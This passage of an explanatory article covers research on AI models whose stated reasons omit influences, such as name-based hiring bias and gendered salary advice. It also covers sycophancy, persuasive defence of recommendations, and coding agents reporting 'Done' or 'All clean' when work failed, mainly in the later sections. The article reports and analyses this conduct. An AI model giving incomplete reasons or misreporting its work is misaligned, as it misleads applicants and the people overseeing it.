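Users can do some of this themselves. Owen could open a new conversation and tell the story as Kate would, including the facts that embarrass him. If the model now blames him, its first verdict depended on his telling. He could also ask for two opposing views of the quarrel. *ELEPHANT* found that with this instruction, GPT-4o's rate of accepting a blameworthy poster's framing was 16 percentage points above that of human commenters, down from 34. Rewriting the message in the third person helped less. It made GPT-4o much less validating, but the model still told both sides they were not at fault 35% of the time,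 down from 40%.

Both people can also use the chatbot together. Couples who did so in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) described it as an impartial third perspective and said it encouraged them to acknowledge each other's feelings instead of arguing about who was right. Using it together gives the model both sides of the story, but only if both people can speak freely in front of each other, and the woman with the controlling partner could not.

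## Hiring and pay: influences the stated reasons leave out

Owen could retell his quarrel from Kate's side and see whether the verdict changed. When a model rejects a CV, the applicant can't run a similar test, because the employer chose the model, wrote the instructions and received the reply. If the applicant's name affected the result, the stated reason probably won't mention it. Researchers find such effects by submitting the same CV many times under different names.

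### How a paired-CV test works

To run a counterfactual test for hiring bias, researchers make two copies of a CV that differ only in the name and pronouns, and ask a model in separate conversations whether to interview the person. They compare the invitation rates over hundreds of CVs, then search the stated reasons for any mention of race or gender. Economists ran similar tests on human employers long before language models existed. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic American study in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than CVs with Black-sounding names.

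In an invented example, a model screens 400 CVs for an accounting job, once under the name Emma Clarke and once under the name Daniel Clarke.

| | Daniel invited | Daniel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Emma invited | 128 | 32 |
| Emma rejected | 12 | 228 |

Emma gets 160 invitations (40%) and Daniel gets 140 (35%). On 44 CVs, only one of the two names gets an invitation, Emma on 32 and Daniel on 12. If the name made no difference, those 44 would split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

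None of the 800 explanations mentions gender. On one CV, the model's stated reason for rejecting Daniel is that two years of audit experience is thin for a competitive post, while its stated reason for inviting Emma is that two years of audit experience is a solid base. Both statements are accurate about the CV, and a fair recruiter might write either.

They also couldn't identify the people who lost an interview because of their name. Some of the 32 CVs would have flipped anyway by chance, just as 12 flipped the other way. The evidence of bias is the surplus of 20, which can't be traced to any particular 20 Daniels.

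### Realistic details bring the gap back

In early tests, telling a model not to discriminate brought the gap close to zero. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked with requests more like those a company would send. They took about 110 real CVs from IT workers, used names and pronouns to signal whether the applicant was Black or white and male or female, and included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt. The gaps stayed small when the prompt contained little else. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page.

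With Meta's details in the prompt, the racial gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight French model, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer would have struggled to predict this pattern from the wording of the prompt.

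Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gap was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained its direction.

They then checked the models' reasons with a keyword search and with GPT-4o, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning trace in a setting where the model invited Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. The decision flipped on 63 CVs, and the trace never mentioned the applicant's race or gender as a factor in any of those cases. Some of the flips were probably noise, with no influence to disclose, but noise can't explain a gap of 10 to 11 points.

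The disclosure rate of zero here is far below the rates in the hint tests, where the lowest rate among Young's twelve models was about 40% of the cases where a model switched its answer. One possible reason is that these prompts told the models not to consider race or gender, so a trace that weighed them would contradict the instructions. If so, telling a model to ignore a factor may be more likely to keep it out of the explanation than out of the decision.

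In one pair, Claude judged the same CV under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The CV described about twenty years of IT work, mostly in the military. Both times, Claude listed the military background and the CV's untidy format as concerns. It invited Williams, citing her transferable core skills, and rejected Baker, citing his lack of experience at a modern technology company. The reason given for rejecting Baker was true, so he would have had trouble disputing it.

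Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's internal calculations. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They did the same for gender. While the model reads a CV, they adjust each list v along the direction u:

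v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures where the list falls along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit gives every applicant the value b, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, which would stay on a CV even if the name were deleted.

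The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also raised the share of candidates that one Gemma model invited in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising the less favoured group's invitation rate to match the other's would lift the average by only half the gap, or about 6 points, so the edit must have changed something else about how that model judged CVs. Applying the edit requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

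### Influences nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks had to choose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. It then rewrites many more applications in two versions, one with the feature and one without. The model under test decides on both versions, and another model checks whether the stated reasons cite the feature.

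The researchers call an influence unmentioned if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the stated reasons include it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Testing many features will produce some false positives, so they divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features. With 50 features, the threshold for each is 0.1%.

The researchers tested seven models on interviews for a software job, loan approvals and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, and their stated reasons left these preferences out. The researchers also found influences that few people would think to check for. QwQ-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two of Google's Gemma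 models approved more loans when applications were written formally.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasons cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

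The definition of "mentioned" is generous. A model that calls an applicant's background irrelevant counts as having mentioned it, even if the background changed the decision. This matters most for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which ranked as the most transparent model because it commented on applicants' demographics so often. In the loan task, it would note them and call them irrelevant to underwriting. When they did affect the decision, this was a false denial, which is arguably worse for the reader than not mentioning them.

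The method also misses any feature that the first model doesn't propose. A rewrite can also change more than it should, and a quality check threw out 42% of the proposed features because of this. When the researchers deliberately gave a model biases and told it to keep them out of its reasoning, the method caught 85% of them. An employer with a few thousand past applications could use a similar method, but a rejected applicant with one CV could not.

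### Advice on what salary to ask for

Applicants also consult models, and the advice they get can depend on who they say they are. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four models to suggest an opening salary request for a job in Denver. The prompt gave the field and level of seniority, and sometimes a sentence such as "I am a female" or "I am a refugee". They ran each combination 30 times. The suggested figures differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between two identities, where chance alone would produce about 20. Women tended to get lower figures than men, and refugees lower figures than expatriates. The researchers then combined the identities with the highest averages into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". The expatriate got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 tests.

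The models had to reply with only a dollar amount, so there were no stated reasons to check. A real user would get reasons, but could read them without learning that another user had received a higher number. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that users also don't have to state their identity in the question, since a chatbot with a memory may know it from earlier conversations.

A larger study with newer models, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), found the same gender gap. The researchers sent four models 80,000 requests about candidates who were identical except for their first names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher pay target for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average was $5,820, but it would have been about $2,500 without Claude, so it is a poor guide to any one model.

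The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. In an earlier round with open-ended questions, 80% of the suggestions to ask for childcare support went to women. None of the prompts mentioned children or what the candidate wanted. The differences closely matched what 500 American adults associated with a traditional caregiver or breadwinner.

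This kind of influence is harder to notice than a low salary target. A woman advised to negotiate for flexible hours because they reduce burnout gets a true and sensible reason, but she doesn't know that the model would have ranked shares higher for a man with the same CV. A lower salary target for women could be defended on the ground that some employers react badly when women ask for more, but the model should then give that reason so that the user can decide whether to take the risk. A user can check for this influence by asking again under a man's name.

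### Why the studies disagree about who benefits

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), an earlier study of CV screening, found the opposite racial preference to the one Karvonen and Marks found, with discrimination falling especially on Black men. The three open models Wilson and Caliskan tested favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*.

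| Study | What the models did | Whom they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked CVs by similarity to a job description | White and male names |
| Karvonen and Marks | Decided whether to interview | Black and female applicants, by up to 12 points |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Decided on interviews, loans and admissions | Minority and female applicants, by up to 6 points |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | Suggested a salary to ask for | Mostly men |
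| Born and colleagues | Suggested a salary to ask for | Men, by $1,594 to $15,915 |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different types of model. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers and score how closely a CV matches a job description. These models don't make decisions or write reasons, and they pick up associations between names and jobs from their training text. The later hiring studies tested chatbots, which companies also train to avoid discrimination. That training may overcorrect, which would explain why the gap reversed, though none of these studies tested this explanation.

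The effect sizes aren't comparable either. The 85% figure measures how often the models preferred white names but not how strongly. A model could slightly prefer white names in most comparisons and still change few interview decisions.

Chatbots favour women for interviews and men on pay. The type of model can't explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did both. The difference more likely comes from the question being asked. Deciding whether to interview someone is a familiar test of fairness, and training text includes many warnings about it. A request for a salary figure may instead produce an answer based on text about what people earn, in which men earn more. This explanation is a guess, but either way, a model that passes a test for bias against women in one task can still disadvantage them in another.

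### What reviewers do with a biased shortlist

Only 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review, according to a survey that Wilson and colleagues cite. Their experiment tested how well human review protects against biased AI recommendations. They asked 528 people in the United States to pick candidates for 16 kinds of job, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias.

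Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick either two white men and one other candidate, or one white man and two others. With no recommendations, people filling high-status jobs chose the mostly white shortlist 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the AI's bias was milder, similar to what the researchers had measured in real embedding models, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them.

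The participants took part online with nothing at stake, and the candidates were designed to be equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Professional recruiters might resist more, but real shortlists also contain near-ties. Each choice in the experiment was defensible on its own, as were the explanations for Emma and Daniel, and a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time has no others to compare it with.

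The university's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a word-sorting task meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes. The paper describes this drop only as a trend, and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

### The right to an explanation

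Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, such as the employer, must provide the explanation even if a human made the final choice. High-risk systems include hiring tools.

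A rejected applicant may not be able to use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law that postponed most duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on paper Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so an employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already includes employment.

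The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice read that condition broadly in its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, the law may still apply when a recruiter approves whatever shortlist a model produces.

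In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual test.

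A model's stated reasons may not meet the "actually applied" standard. The easiest way for an employer to answer a request is to forward what the model wrote. Todd Baker would then be told that he lacked experience at a modern technology company. The employer may sincerely believe this, so it wouldn't be a pretext, which was the issue in a dismissal case involving the games company Krafton. Legally requiring employers to give honest reasons does little to prevent them from giving incomplete ones.

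The right is still worth having because it can let an applicant learn that a model was involved and find factual mistakes, such as a misread date that made the model see a five-year gap in someone's career. It can't reveal a bias that appears only across many applicants. Even a counterfactual answer about one person is unreliable unless the employer repeats the test many times on the version of the model that made the decision.

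New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the results have been published, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of model bias in HR. Such an audit could find the gap between Emma and Daniel in the totals, without relying on any of the model's explanations. It would have to use the employer's own prompt, though, because the models that Karvonen and Marks tested would have looked nearly fair if given only bare CVs and an instruction not to discriminate.

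## Whether reading or questioning the reasons exposes mistakes

A rejected applicant who receives a model's reasons may notice a misread date, because they know their own career. But most people ask a model for advice because they don't know the answer, so they have to judge from the reasons whether the model's answer is right. Researchers measure how well people do this by showing them a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept.

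### Eight exam problems, half with wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people science problems too hard for most of them. The participants had finished secondary school, and the problems came from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment, so they had some reason to read carefully.

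The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the explanations and the two-sided arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
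|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Explanation in its favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

People accepted the most wrong answers when they read an explanation supporting the answer, and the fewest when they read arguments for and against it. Even the two best groups, those who read the trace and those who read both sides, judged correctly only 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

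The paper also reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because exactly half the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers accepted:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With arguments on both sides, recall was 67.7% and precision was 59.1%, so the formula gives 67.7 × 40.9 ÷ 59.1 = 46.9%, which matches the table. The formula gives about 53% for the answer alone, and its results for the other conditions are also within about a percentage point of the published shares.

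### Why the paper's own measure points the other way

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, shown in the last column of the table. This share was highest when people saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and explanations increased false trust.

If people saw 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones with no explanation, they would accept about 60 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong (54 of 114). With an explanation in favour, they would accept 74 right answers and 58 wrong ones, so 44% would be wrong (58 of 132). False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, therefore falls even though people accept more wrong answers, because the explanation increases acceptance of right answers even more. Someone who wants to know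 how many bad answers they would act on needs the share of wrong answers that people accept, which rises from 54% to 58%.

The researchers attribute the high false trust among participants who saw no explanation to their limited knowledge. But the other groups came from the same population, so limited knowledge can't explain why they did better.

In the paper's own results, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it must have given readers some information. Yet the paper calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". The summary led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, though by smaller margins than the two-sided arguments did. The paper says that only the two-sided arguments had both effects.

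### What 25 people per group can show

Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the margin of error is about 10 points for a share near 50% and about 14 points for the difference between two groups. People shown arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers 11 points less often than people shown a one-sided explanation, which is the largest gap, and 7 points less often than people shown the answer alone. Chance could explain either gap, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because each person contributed about four of the judgments.

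A study would need roughly 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 11 points, and about 180 in each group for a gap of 7 points. The clearest difference in the table is that the trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%. That difference would be statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons. Two-sided arguments are therefore promising but unproven.

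### The reasons people found helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces. The explanations were more plausible, but DeepSeek-V3 wrote them after the fact, about another model's answers. The traces should have rated higher, because DeepSeek-R1 at least wrote them on the way to its own answers.

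People accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. But they correctly judged whether the answer was right less often when they called the trace helpful (55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7%). Part of this pattern may come from the order of the questions, since someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to say its trace helped. Either way, people's feeling that they understand the model's reasoning is poor evidence that its answer is right.

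### Comparison with two larger experiments

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both or neither. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants found many of the wrong answers more believable than the right ones.

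In a smaller preliminary study with ChatGPT, 9 of 16 people thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Kim and colleagues instead define an explanation as details that support an answer, whether or not those details influenced the model.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say it needed more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a control group saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

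The three experiments differ in many ways, but each compared answers with and without a supporting explanation. The figures for Kim and colleagues are for answers without links.

| Experiment | Right answers accepted, without and with an explanation | Wrong answers accepted, without and with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
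| Warren and colleagues | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase over-reliance. Warren and colleagues found no significant effect and conclude that explanations need not increase over-reliance when people can inspect the evidence. In all three experiments, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four points. Chance could explain each rise on its own, but their similarity suggests that the two groups mostly disagree about how to describe a small effect. A supporting explanation probably makes people slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer, and in two of the experiments it made them much more likely to accept a correct one.

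### Longer explanations and stated doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), but the researchers varied the explanation's length separately from its tone. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. Some participants saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

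People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a person gave more confidence to a randomly drawn right answer than to a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, with no reliable difference.

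The models had better information than their explanations conveyed. The probabilities they assigned internally to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the normal explanations scored about 0.6. Opening with a phrase such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at spotting doubtful answers.

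But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one. Someone who asks about a career move may face the same problem when the model's answer expresses uncertainty.

### When checking is cheap

Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and that those who accept a bad answer have often decided checking isn't worth it. In its experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do alone, but people used them less when they were difficult to understand. A larger bonus for doing the task properly also reduced over-reliance.

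This helps explain the newer results. Palod and colleagues' participants lacked the knowledge they needed to check a page of calculus. By contrast, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which anyone comparing the two numbers can see is less than half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, but most still accepted them (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent).

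In the job example, the user can easily check "the pay is 15% higher" against the offer letter. "Smaller firms promote people faster" sounds just as certain but is harder to check.

Sources can also make checking easier, if people open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers back to 76.9%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

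When the model's answer was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so opening a link may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also found that the study's links were all genuine and mostly accurate, which makes them more reliable than many links in real use, because AI search tools often cite pages that don't support what they say.

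Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents in the same window as the verdict, one click away. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The task may also have encouraged this, since it asked people directly whether to rely on the AI. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. Some readers evidently used the explanation in place of the documents.

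The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants looked for other signs of reliability and sometimes found documents more credible because they contained statistics. This habit is risky with a chatbot, which can produce figures as easily as any other text.

### Consultants who questioned the model

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues examined how GPT-4 replied when Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned its suggestions. The consultants used the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from the business school where Kellogg teaches. Walsh gives the sample as 72 consultants who tried to validate the output. Stackpole (2026) gives it as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical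 Tricks*, which probably includes people who did the task without challenging the model.

When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it. At first it added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. In one reply it apologised "for the confusion" and then said the consultant had not provided financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of analysis nobody had asked for, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgment.

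The volume of information may matter more than the flattery. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, which the researchers attribute to how quickly they supply large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. These were contests of persuasion, whereas the consultants had asked for analysis, but a model that answers a doubt with ten new figures still gives the user more to check.

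The consultants' study cannot show that GPT-4 talked anyone out of a correct view. The published accounts describe no comparison group that checked the answer in another way, and they don't report how many consultants changed their minds. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. If GPT-4's recommendation was sound, it was reasonable to support it with more data when consultants questioned it. The study also classifies replies so broadly that almost any reply would count as persuasion, since calculations and apologies count as appeals to credibility, and cited figures as appeals to logic.

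Other studies have found the opposite problem. University of Arizona News' *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes tests in which seven models gave in to users who were wrong. Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back on its personal guidance. The two findings are compatible, because models differ and a model can flatter a user while keeping its recommendation. But together they mean that a user learns little from whether a model stands firm, since it may defend a bad answer or abandon a good one. Asking "are you sure?" gives the model no new information in either case.

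Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral replies and having a separate AI system criticise the output. Checking outside the chat has the strongest case because it is the only one that doesn't depend on more text from a model. For example, the New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court decision was real needed to check a legal database instead.

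### Asking for the case against

Users can easily ask for what the most successful group in Palod and colleagues' study received. For example, a manager who has been told to launch in March can ask for the strongest reasons why March would be a mistake, and then check the ones that refer to facts.

A model will supply objections even when nothing is wrong. For one integral that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, the text against its answer contained only warnings that someone might misapply the symmetry rule or make a mistake in the integration. Objections like these could apply to any solution. The equivalent in advice is "the new job may not work out". "The firm has only one layer of managers" is more useful, because the applicant can check whether it is true.

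Generic objections can also lead people to reject right answers. Participants accepted 67.7% of right answers when they read both sides, compared with 74.0% when they read only the case in favour. If those acceptance rates held at other levels of accuracy, two-sided arguments would produce more correct judgments overall only if the model was wrong more than about 36% of the time. Current models are wrong much less often than that on many factual questions, though nobody knows the figure for advice about jobs or relationships. Asking for the case against therefore makes most sense when accepting bad advice would do much more harm than rejecting good advice, as when the advice is to resign from a secure job.

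### Opening sources and forming a view first

Asking for sources helps mainly with the factual parts of an answer, and only if the user reads the sources and finds the claim in them. Much personal advice depends on facts that no web page contains. The person with the job offer could instead ask someone at the logistics firm how many people it promoted last year.

The evidence for forming a view first is more indirect. Warren and colleagues list cognitive forcing, in which people must give their own answer before they see the system's, among the established ways to reduce over-reliance, but their experiment didn't test it. Palod and colleagues asked people who said they knew an answer to give it before seeing the AI's. When the AI's answer came without an explanation, those people judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, but they also knew more about the problem, so the order may have made no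 difference.

Advice can sway people who already have a view. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them, then saw a different estimate that the researchers had invented and labelled as coming from an AI. People became less confident after seeing it, especially if they rejected it. Among those whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those who were unsure moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those who were confident. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have fallen without it.

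Even so, writing down a view takes little effort and gives the user something to compare with the model's answer. Before opening the chat, the person with the job offer could note which way they lean and which fact would change their mind, such as the firm's promotion record. If the model's answer differs from theirs, they can look up that fact. It helps to leave their own verdict out of the message, because the model's answer may shift towards it without any acknowledgement.

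## Project work: estimates, progress reports and explanations after a failure

When a project manager asks a model how long a job will take, nobody has done the work yet, so the manager has less to check the estimate against than someone weighing a job offer, who can look up the firm's promotion record. If a model then carries out part of the project, the manager may also depend on its report of what it has finished and, after a failure, its explanation of what went wrong.

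### Forecasts and schedules

In an experiment that Harvard Business Review described in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and made forecasts. Some consulted ChatGPT, and others talked with their peers. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the ChatGPT users were more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate.

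The study is limited evidence that using ChatGPT makes forecasts less accurate, because everyone forecast the price of the same share, Nvidia. If the price had risen further, the same optimism could have made the ChatGPT users the more accurate group. The optimism matters more to project managers than the accuracy result, since people already tend to underestimate how long work will take. But the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had climbed steeply, and a chatbot may be less optimistic about a project with no such trend to extrapolate.

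A model's schedule usually comes with a breakdown, which makes the total look calculated. Suppose a manager asks a model how long three people will need to move a company's customer records to a new system. The manager then asks again in a separate conversation, adding that the director is hoping for ten weeks.

| Task | Weeks, no target mentioned | Weeks, director hopes for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up the old records | 3 | 2 |
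| Build the import | 5 | 4 |
| Test it | 4 | 3 |
| Train the staff | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 10 |

Both replies give the same reasons: the records are in two formats, the import has to deal with duplicates, and the sales staff have never used the new system. In each reply, the figures for the tasks add up to the total. But the reply would look the same whether the model estimated each task and added the figures or started from a total that seemed right and divided it among the tasks. Claude did something like the second when it wrote steps that led to a hinted answer in a maths problem. A manager who saw only the ten-week version would find nothing missing from the reasons, although the schedule was four weeks shorter because of what the director hoped for.

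A counterfactual test works here too. If the manager says that the records are all in one format, the estimate for the clean-up should fall. The manager can also ask about each task in a separate conversation, without mentioning a total or a deadline. If the four answers total 17 weeks, the ten-week figure probably didn't come from adding up the tasks. Both tests need several attempts, and neither shows that an estimate is right. The best way to check that is to compare the estimate with how long the company's last import took.

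A model's list of project risks can be as generic as its objections to a job offer. A specific risk, such as "Only one of the three people understands the old system", is worth acting on, but the model can include it only if the manager has supplied that fact.

Coding agents, models that do software tasks in several steps by editing files and running commands, also plan their own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used such agents. In 535 of them, the agent both kept a task list and described its next steps in prose. The two kinds of plan agreed poorly, scoring 0.275 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Timing may explain much of the gap, because agents typically write the list early, from the user's request, and the prose later, after reading the code. Still, a manager who treats the early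 list as the project plan may be following steps that the agent has since dropped. Neither this study nor the share-price experiment measured how accurately models estimate a schedule.

### How an agent can report success and be wrong

When an agent stops work on a task, it usually writes a short report of what it did. It produces this report the way it produces any other text, so it may write "all tests pass" because that is a likely ending for such a report.

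*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a developer challenged a report and the agent admitted a mistake. In one, the developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes waiting for approval. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded it to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request hadn't changed.

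Another agent ran a tool that checks code for errors, but kept only the line of output showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the tool can print that line even when it finds errors. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

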